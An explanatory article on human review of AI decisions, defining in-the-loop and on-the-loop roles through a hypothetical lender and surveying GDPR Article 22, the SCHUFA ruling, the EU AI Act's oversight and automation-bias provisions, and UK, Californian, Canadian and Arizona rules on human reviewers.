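# Human Review of AI Decisions for Legal Compliance, Expert Knowledge and Human Preferences

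## What a human in the loop is, and the three jobs given to that person

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks, supplements or corrects an AI system's output. Banks use it for loans, hospitals for scans, welfare agencies for benefit claims and armies for choosing targets. A human in the loop must act before an AI output takes effect. A human on the loop watches a running system and can step in, but does not have to act on each decision.

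Organisations give humans in the loop up to three jobs: checking decisions against the law, supplying knowledge the model lacks, and showing which outputs people want. One employee may do all three, often under a job title that doesn't mention any of them.

### One loan application, from data to correction

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month, and a model recommends approving or refusing each one. In 500 cases the recommendation is wrong, meaning that a full re-examination of the file would change it. The lender's reviewers, who check individual outputs and can change them, have a total of 1,000 hours a month, or six minutes per case if they look at every case. At this pace, a reviewer checks ten files an hour and sees a wrong recommendation about once every two hours, with nothing on the screen to mark it.

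A self-employed plumber fills in a lender's application form, and the lender adds her bank statements and credit history. A clerk may then check that the income on the form matches the statements. From this data, the model produces a low score and a recommendation to refuse. Nobody at the lender intervenes while the model runs, although people had already chosen its training data and set the score below which it recommends refusal.

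A reviewer then opens the file, reads the recommendation and accepts it, asks for more information, or overrides it with her own decision. The decision takes effect when the lender sends its letter. The lender records the data, the recommendation, what the reviewer did and any reasons she wrote down. Mistakes can be corrected months later. A senior employee might reopen the plumber's file after she complains, or an auditor might read a quarter's refusals, notice that the model counts irregular income against applicants, and have it retrained.

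In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on how to regulate human-in-the-loop systems, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that humans select the data, frame the question, act on the answer and evaluate the results. Who counts as "in the loop" therefore depends on how one defines the task. In their example, a lift has had no human in the loop since lift operators disappeared if the task is to move the car up and down, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, the lender's reviewers are in the loop if "the decision" means the letter, but nobody is if it means the score.

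### In the loop and on the loop

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) observe that writers use "human in the loop" inconsistently, applying it both to an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose to classify such people by their causal role. They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, modify or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

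One way to apply the test is to imagine all the lender's reviewers being absent for a week. If no letters go out because every recommendation needs a reviewer's sign-off, the reviewers were in the loop. If letters go out at midnight unless a reviewer stops them, they will all go out, including the wrong ones, and the reviewers were on the loop.

Older classifications give this difference no special weight. On the well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer carries out its suggestion at level five if the human approves, while at level six the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. On that scale, this is one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux call it a change in kind. If the reviewer does nothing, the computer acts at level six but not at level five.

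Gates differ in what they cover. Amazon reportedly wants senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. A gate can also apply to only one outcome. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, allows the system to build a queue for human review but not to reject anyone on its own. A lender that copied this rule could let approvals through automatically and hold every refusal for a person. Its reviewers would be in the loop for refusals and, at most, on the loop for approvals.

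A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it is, so someone who clicks "approve" all day without reading is in the loop. Baum and Laux accept this, since their term describes only a person's position in the process, whether or not she does any good there. They reserve "human oversight" for someone on the loop who has the preparation and the means to reduce risk, and they conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. They read the EU's two main provisions on human review as differing in the same way.

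Other authors define the term differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in one particular decision made with an algorithm, including many people whom others would describe as "on the loop". In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) classify systems by who is in charge. They use "human in the loop" only when the AI decides and people supply labels, corrections or advice, and "AI in the loop" when a person decides and the AI assists. Fraud detection falls in the first group, since the model flags transactions and humans confirm them, and investment advice falls in the second. Control over a decision can differ from influence on its outcome. If no account is frozen until an employee confirms the flag, she can block the freeze, yet she may add little to what the model has already settled. Reviewers with six minutes per file could easily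 end up in that position.

People on the loop can also act at different times. Baum and Laux call the role synchronous when a person can intervene before a given output takes effect, like a supervisor with a stop button for tonight's letters. It is asynchronous when she reviews past decisions and changes how the system will behave, as the auditor did with irregular income. It is anticipatory when she sets limits in advance and can revise them, such as by barring the model from refusing any loan below a certain sum. Only synchronous intervention can change the plumber's letter before it goes out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third category, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. This kind of control scales well, but it catches harm to individuals late.

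We can also infer little from a person's position in the process about how independently she thinks. Baum and Laux ask whether she could have reached the same judgment without the system. A judge who weighs a risk score against her own reading of the case could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display could not. Most reviewers fall somewhere between the two, and the lender partly decides where its reviewers fall. A reviewer who reads the bank statements before seeing the score is closer to the judge. One who sees only the score and a list of machine-generated reasons has much less to check them against, even though both reviewers have the same position in the process.

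### Three jobs

In legal review, the reviewer checks whether the lender may lawfully make the decision. Suppose the rules forbid the lender to count parental leave against an applicant. The reviewer sees that the model recommended refusal because of a six-month gap in earnings, finds in the file that the gap was parental leave, and overrides the recommendation. She must know the rule and be able to recognise a case that falls under it, but she needs no private knowledge of the applicant.

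Some legal work of this kind happens before any individual case arises. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) describes a pipeline at Meta in which an AI system drafts an interpretation of new regulatory text. Human specialists see the draft next to the source and give final approval, because a single invented obligation or missed exemption can put the company out of compliance.

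A reviewer with expert knowledge can supply relevant information that the model lacks. Suppose the plumber's income fell because a flood closed her workshop for three months. The model's data included the fall in income but not the flood, while a reviewer from the same town knows about the flood and knows that the workshop has reopened. In a medical example from Crootof and colleagues, a system calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the physician knows that her patient, a Jehovah's Witness, will refuse one.

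The job assumes that the expert has something the model lacks. If she has only the same file, she can still catch an error, but her agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that a clinician may make a similar mistake about an AI's opinion, treating it as new evidence when it is drawn from the same patient data she has already used to form her own.

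Preference feedback consists of ratings, comparisons, corrections or comments that show which outputs people want. Suppose the lender also uses an AI system to draft its refusal letters. A rater, meaning a person who gives feedback used to adjust a system's behaviour, reads two drafts and picks the one that tells the applicant plainly what she could change. The developer then uses many such choices to adjust the system. If both drafts are lawful and accurate, no fact about the law or the applicant makes the rater's choice correct. The job assumes that the rater has the authority to choose, either because her own wishes ought to count or because she may speak for people whose wishes ought to count.

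That authority is often unclear. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) notes that the usual methods of training on human feedback fit a model to the pooled preferences of a population rather than to the working methods of the professional who directs it. Within an organisation, the difficulty is that people of different rank decide different things. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) separates the practical decision-maker, such as a caseworker who decides single cases, from the strategic one, such as a politician or regulator who sets values and long-term goals. If the lender retrains its model on reviewers' overrides, its caseworkers start to shape lending policy, even if nobody meant them to.

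By Baum and Laux's test, the rater is usually not in the loop, because no letter is held for her decision. Her choice changes later letters, so she corrects the system with a delay, whereas the legal reviewer and the expert can both change the case in front of them.

An organisation can divide these jobs among several people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that it must assign oversight deliberately and can distribute the work: an operator watches single outputs, a domain expert takes borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors what passes between operators and developers. The organisation should also decide what powers each person has. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asks auditors to state whether a reviewer may correct a result, reject it, approve continued operation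 or stop the system. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, lists several practical questions as unsettled, including who should review which cases, how to resolve disagreements and how to use experts' feedback.

### From Fitts's list to nine roles

The idea of dividing work between people and machines by their strengths long predates current AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at", as The Straits Times recounts. Engineers came to call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Today's version gives repetitive work to the machine and judgment that depends on context to the person. The phrase "human in the loop" also has roots in control engineering. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes Thomas Sheridan's definition of human supervisory control, in which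 operators intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it while the computer runs the control loop.

The supervisor's job turned out to be hard. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took steps that uncovered the reactor core. Crootof and colleagues recount that an instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), as Baum and Laux summarise it, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation changes the human's part without removing it, and often makes the remaining work more demanding when the person has less practice and is less engaged. For example, a loan officer who decided every application knew what an ordinary file looked like. If the lender automates the easy cases, her successor sees mainly hard ones and has to judge them with less experience.

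Crootof and colleagues build on this work when they warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", the belief that adding a human to a machine yields the strengths of both. The combination also creates new failures, such as botched handovers, confusing screens and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking). But their own material shows that a human can help. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure the reviewers' effect, but it is consistent with review removing many errors and missing many others.

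Their remedy starts with saying what the human is for. They list nine roles, here with invented examples from the lender.

| Role | Purpose | A reviewer at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit general rules to unusual cases, counter bias | Overrides a refusal that rests on a misread bank statement |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halts all letters after a data feed breaks |
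| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Explains a refusal to the applicant |
| Dignitary | Spare people from treatment as mere data | Hears the applicant before deciding |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Signs the file |
| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something | Appears on the process chart, whatever she does |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Limits how fast refusals can go out |
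| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keeps a loan officer's post |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Guides applicants through the system |

Legal review and expert knowledge fall mainly under the corrective role, though legal review can also serve justification and accountability. Preference feedback doesn't clearly fit any of the roles, because the paper's definition of a human in the loop covers only people involved in a particular decision.

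Accountability is the most disputed role. *Society-in-the-Loop* presents it as a benefit because a person who would bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it. The benefit depends on her also having the means to prevent it. Crootof and colleagues borrow M.C. Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, and who may have had no real power to prevent it.

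The nine roles also require very different amounts of work, and several have nothing to do with accuracy. Six minutes a file is plenty if the lender employs reviewers so that a named person is accountable for each refusal, but the time matters a great deal if they are supposed to find the 500 wrong recommendations. A signature on every file is not evidence that anyone has found those errors.

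## What the law asks of a human reviewer

Some laws restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so a lender can avoid the restriction by adding a human reviewer, even one who never catches an error. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, works this way. Under the EU's AI Act, adding a reviewer does not exempt high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the organisations involved must make the reviewer's oversight effective. The same reviewer could satisfy either law and fall short under the other.

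### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision (one made without meaningful human involvement) if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Although worded as a right, Article 22 works as a prohibition with three exceptions. A lender may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

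A person can therefore get involved at two points. If a reviewer takes a real part in the decision before the refusal goes out, the prohibition doesn't apply. If the lender lawfully automates the refusal, the plumber can ask for a person to review it afterwards.

The GDPR doesn't define how much human involvement is enough. In its 2018 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, her involvement is a "token gesture". A loan officer who needs her manager's permission for every override would have trouble passing this test, and so would a temp who has never learned how lending works. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) treats the guidelines as an important contribution to the debate.

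Much of the argument about Article 22 now centers on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had sent a bank a score estimating how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and the bank refused her. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision, since the bank chooses whom to lend to. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract (case C-634/21). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also saw a gap in SCHUFA's reading, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't produced and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made.

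Corrêa and colleagues read the ruling as requiring human involvement that is significant and capable of influencing the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) read it more broadly in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, arguing that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on a machine's earlier output, even when the person responsible had full power to decide otherwise. This extends the judgment somewhat, because the Court was ruling on the agency's score and did not directly assess the bank's employee. But the Court's reasoning does suggest that a formal power to decide otherwise is not enough to keep a decision from counting as automated.

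How often reviewers follow a score is ambiguous evidence of whether they draw too strongly on it. At the hypothetical lender, the model is right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, so a team of perfect reviewers would agree with it 95% of the time, while a team that approved everything unread would agree 100% of the time. To tell the two teams apart, a court would have to look at what happened in the 500 cases the model got wrong, and nobody has a list of them.

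The Court also required guidance for reviewers in an earlier case on airline passenger records (C-817/19), in which police units checked people whom an automated system had flagged. As Corrêa and colleagues recount, member states had to give the officers clear and precise rules to guide and support their individual reviews. Without such rules, officers may have the authority to overrule the system but not know what would justify doing so.

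### The British and Californian versions

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new provisions taking effect on 5 February 2026. A significant decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was the product of profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. For most personal data, Parliament removed the ban on solely automated decisions, so organisations may automate fully as long as they inform people, hear their representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

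The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator, describes meaningful review in its guidance on AI. It expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the system. It also warns against applying recommendations routinely.

California's privacy regulator wrote a similar test into binding rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Otherwise, the business generally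 has to give notice and offer an opt-out, although it can avoid the opt-out by providing an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

The Californian test is more demanding than one based on competence and authority because it also requires the reviewer to analyse the output. A manager can confirm that an employee is able to overrule the system by checking her job description and training record, but he needs to know what she did with the file to confirm that she analysed the output along with the bank statements.

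### The incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer

All three regimes relax the rules for organisations that add a human reviewer. An EU lender avoids a prohibition, a British lender avoids a set of safeguards, and a Californian business avoids notices and opt-outs. The objection is that this rewards organisations for using the cheapest reviewer who qualifies. Suppose our lender cuts its review budget from 1,000 hours a month to 100, which leaves 36 seconds per file. Its process chart would look the same, and it could still claim that a competent employee with authority decided each case. The plumber might then be worse off than if the lender had openly automated the decision, because she would at least have been entitled to ask for a person to look at her file.

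According to Corrêa and colleagues, human review becomes a formality when reviewers have too little time to assess the output, too little training, or no formal authority to overrule it. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the law leaves the required level of human involvement unclear, and that it is almost impossible for an outsider to show whether a human really made the decision.

Defenders of these laws can reply that regulators and courts may examine how decisions are made in practice. The token-gesture test exists for this purpose, and in the SCHUFA ruling the judges looked beyond the formal division of labour. Proof is also less of a problem than it seems, because the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate their own compliance. A lender that claims real human review should be able to produce the records, and it would struggle to explain a log with 36 seconds between approvals.

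These replies hold only when somebody checks what reviewers do. A refused applicant rarely sees the log, and she may not know that a model was involved. A high standard may also discourage human review. If the lender can't be confident that its reviewers will qualify, it may stop using them, rely on the contract exception and offer a human only to applicants who complain. That would help confident, well-informed applicants more than others. On balance, the objection seems right about the incentive, and the practical answer is to inspect what reviewers do, which most of the legal tests describe in little detail.

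### Which systems fall under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends first on its use. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses that include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

A lender can't take its system out of the high-risk category by hiring a human reviewer. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a law-firm summary, the Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose or field of use, so it doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk. The Act requires human oversight once a system is in that category.

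Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list isn't classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk. A system can qualify if it looks for patterns in earlier decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this exemption because the provider, which develops the system, assesses before launch whether it qualifies, and the Act sets no standard for the reviewer on whom the exemption depends. The Act's provision on automation bias wouldn't address a reviewer's overreliance on the output, because it covers only high-risk systems. The gap is narrower for lending, since a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, and scoring an applicant's creditworthiness is profiling.

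The main duties fall on the provider and the deployer, the body that uses the system. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that an organisation can also become a provider without meaning to, for example by using a general-purpose AI tool to sift job applications.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

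Article 14 is the Act's provision on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of July 2026, has five paragraphs.

The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used properly or misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Accuracy matters only so far as it serves that aim. Among the lender's 500 wrong recommendations, the aim clearly covers a refusal that penalises parental leave, but mostly doesn't cover an approval that will cost the lender money.

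Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a lending system could build in a screen that holds a refusal until the reviewer has opened the bank statements, and could specify that the lender have two employees share the difficult files.

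The fourth paragraph lists five abilities that the provider must make possible for the people who carry out oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) To understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. The lender's reviewer would need to know, for instance, that the model handles irregular income badly.
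- (b) To remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.
- (c) To interpret the output correctly. A score of 40 might mean a 40% chance of default or a place among the weakest applicants, and she has to know which.
- (d) To decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
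- (e) To intervene or interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. At the lender, this might mean holding every letter until someone has found the fault.

Corrêa and colleagues sort these five abilities into those for understanding and those for acting. None of them requires the reviewer to open every file, so a person on the loop could have all five.

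Only the fifth paragraph requires human confirmation before a decision can go ahead. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the ground that two checks would be disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border agencies have obvious uses for the technology.

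Because Article 14 mostly permits on-the-loop oversight, complying with it doesn't remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR. If the lender's letters go out by default, most refusals might remain solely automated even with a well-trained supervisor who has every ability on the list. The EU's data protection authorities suggested in a joint opinion that qualified oversight could ensure compliance with Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier, citing SCHUFA, answer that a decision may still be automated even when the provider and deployer have met all their oversight duties. Their view follows more naturally from the two texts, since Article 14 governs how organisations build and staff a system, while Article 22 depends on how a particular decision was made.

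### What the deployer must add

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. VDE, a German engineering association, lists further tasks for the deployer: following the provider's instructions, implementing the oversight measures, making sure that the input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. Otherwise the deployer may organise the work as it likes.

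The Act's requirement of "support" could be read to include enough time to review each file. Six minutes may be too little for someone who has to read three months of bank statements, but the Act sets no minimum, and a lender could argue that six minutes is enough for most files.

Corrêa and colleagues criticise the way the Act divides this work. The provider chooses most of the measures but knows little about where people will use the system, while the deployer knows the setting but mainly carries out the provider's choices. The Act does not oblige them to cooperate on oversight before use begins. The reviewer comes last and is in the weakest position, yet she may be held responsible for failures that others designed. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that the provider's duty to monitor its product after sale partly remedies this, since it can bring in information from deployers, but they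 also argue for a dialogue before first use. A lender could start one by showing the developer its reviewers' screens and workloads.

Some deployers, including those that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, and the assessment must describe their oversight arrangements. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was consulting on a draft template for the assessment in November 2026. Once the template is final, these deployers will have to use it and send the results to the supervising authority.

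### What applies when

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them that July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

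The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act applies to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender that does not significantly change the design of an old credit model could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely, although Article 22 already applies to it.

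The guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. But *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that there is no formal timetable for adoption.

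The technical standard on human oversight is also unfinished, and its number has changed. Older descriptions, including a guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refer to prEN 18229-1 as a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, the draft with that number, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covered only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The listing for the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows a public enquiry that ran until 7 October 2026. In the same month, according to the European Parliament, only a standard on quality management had been published.

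Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards may skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. When they do, comments from the enquiry go into the next version, so the first edition could still contain a test for automation bias even if an expert pointed out this autumn that it doesn't work.

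In November 2025 the Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR that would let a lender rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The July 2026 regulation did not enact this change. It amends the AI Act and two other regulations, on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR.

### Automation bias: awareness and causes

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism concerns ability (b) in Article 14. To their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act mentions, and the legislative history doesn't explain the choice. They are more troubled that providers must enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the bias, because awareness may do little about its causes.

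Psychologists have linked automation bias to characteristics of the reviewer, such as tiredness or conscientiousness, and to other factors, including her training, her accountability for results, the design of the screen, her workload, the complexity of the task and the people around her. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and much of the rest. Yet Article 14 places the duty on the provider, and Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this mismatch to the Act's basis in European product-safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product.

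They expect many providers to treat the duty as a duty to notify. In practice, a reviewer who handles ten files an hour might see a line at the top of her screen reminding her that people tend to over-trust automated recommendations, and then move on to the next file.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Researchers usually establish automation bias through experiments, which would be expensive to run after the event. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only practical option for now. A psychologist could examine what information reviewers received and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

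Even the expert needs a correct answer to compare the decisions with, and there may be none. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, the provider of a recruitment system sets its own fairness threshold, which is that every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The system selects three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result falls below the threshold. The reviewer might still consider it fair, since one more woman would have made the numbers equal, and EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics than on context. If she lets the result stand, no one can tell from that decision alone whether she deferred to the system or exercised her own judgment.

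The Act's drafters had reasonable grounds for not setting a detailed legal duty on automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier supply some of them. Scientists are still uncertain what causes the bias in high-risk uses and what reduces it, so a detailed duty could have required the wrong remedy. Pressure to reduce the bias might also lead reviewers to override correct outputs. A provider worried about liability could fill the screen with doubts about the system's reliability, and applicants would suffer some of the harm from the resulting errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest the legislature may have accepted this risk because it preferred human mistakes to a transfer of power to machines.

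A second defence is that other parts of the Act require more than ability (b). Article 14 requires effective oversight, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet this standard without assessing whether its measures work. They also read the deployer's duty to ensure competence, training and support as covering the causes that the deployer controls. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it yet.

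They thought an amendment to the Act unlikely in the near future, so they recommended filling the gap with technical standards that refer to the current state of research. The EU did amend the Act a year later, but it left the wording on awareness unchanged. There is more progress in the draft standard. The contents list of DIN's edition has one heading for awareness of automation bias, another for testing for it, and a third for overload and conflict. Testing would go beyond a warning on the screen. But the presumption of conformity applies to providers, who cannot test the lender's staffing levels in their laboratories. Whether deployers must address the causes they control would still depend on how regulators interpret the word "support".

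### Laws that require a human decision

Some rules outside the EU combine features of both approaches. They offer no exemption for human involvement, and they require a person to make the decision.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to the federal government since April 2019. Departments use a standard questionnaire to rate the impact of their own systems from I to IV, and the rating determines whether a human must make the final decision. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects on people are serious and hard to reverse, a human must make the final decision. Training requirements for staff also rise with the level.

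Arizona's HB 2175 has applied to health insurers since 1 July 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim or a request for prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the case individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That wording covers a junior colleague's note as well as a model's output. Approvals need no such review, so insurers can still automate them.

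California has added a law on employment to its privacy rules. Enacted in September 2026, it concerns the firing of workers by AI alone.

| Rule | Who reviews | Competence | Authority | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person involved before the decision, or on request after a permitted automated one | Enough to change the decision, under the 2018 guidelines | To change the decision | May 2018 |
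| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns | Necessary competence and training, with support | To disregard, override, reverse or stop | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people, separately, for remote biometric identification | Necessary competence and training | To confirm or reject a match before anyone acts on it | 2 December 2027 |
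| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person with meaningful involvement, or on request after an automated decision | Set out in regulator guidance | To go against the system, under the same guidance | 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | A person who analyses the output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | 1 January 2027 |
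| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | A human who makes the final decision | Training that rises with the level | To make the final decision | April 2019 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | Independent medical judgment | To decide on the denial | 1 July 2026 |

Authority is the most consistent requirement in the table and among the easiest to grant on paper. None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A lender with 10,000 files a month has to set both itself and later persuade a regulator that they were adequate.

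## How a compliance review works, from selection to record

The lender also has to design the review procedure, which the earlier example of the applicant on parental leave illustrates. She is a physiotherapist applying for a €15,000 loan. Her bank statements show no salary from March to August, so the model recommends refusal. Her application includes a letter from her employer explaining the leave.

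### Which files reach a reviewer

The lender must first decide which of its 10,000 monthly files a person will read. Writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim suggest looking for the points where a system makes decisions with financial, legal or health effects. In their example, a chatbot that tells customers where to find a form needs only periodic checks, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person.

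At the lender, refusals do the most harm to applicants. Suppose the model recommends 3,000 refusals a month. If the lender spends 900 of its 1,000 review hours on them, each file gets 18 minutes instead of six. At the same pace, the other 100 hours cover about 330 approvals, which the lender should pick at random. Without that sample, the lender might not notice if the model began approving loans that people can't afford. If the lender reviewed only low-confidence recommendations, it could miss the physiotherapist's case, where the model's confidence may be high.

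Some selection happens before cases reach a reviewer. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff. They describe a hiring process in which software extracts information from CVs, scores candidates and draws up a shortlist, and recruiters make the final choice. A recruiter could read every shortlisted file carefully and never see a good candidate the software had left out.

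### What the reviewer sees

A legal reviewer needs the application, the supporting documents, the recommendation, the model's main reasons for it and the rules that apply, but some reviewers get much less. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* (Knight) describes queues at large US health insurers in which each item comes with a confidence score and a suggested action. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch. CureIS Healthcare, which produced the article, sells to the industry and therefore has an interest in making current practice look poor.

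Suppose the lender's screen lists "irregular earnings" as the main reason for refusing the physiotherapist. The reviewer will learn about the leave only if she can open the employer's letter and has time to read it. The lender may also be unable to show her much about the model. Punzi and colleagues point out that a company building its system on another firm's general-purpose model may not get the technical information it needs, which makes oversight harder for whoever uses the system.

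### Rules for software and questions for people

Software can enforce a rule if someone can specify in advance which facts decide the case, and if those facts are in the data. An age limit meets both conditions, so checking dates of birth by hand wastes a reviewer's time. A person has to make the decision if important facts are missing from the data, or if the rule uses a word like "proportionate" that requires judgment in each case.

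| Constraint | What software can do | What the reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant must be 18 | Block the application | Nothing, unless the date of birth looks false |
| The file must contain proof of income | Hold the file until a document arrives | Whether the document is credible |
| Requests for information must be proportionate | Count the documents requested | Whether a small loan justifies asking for two years of statements |
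| A missed payment counts unless its cause was exceptional | Find the missed payment | Whether a month in hospital was an exceptional cause |
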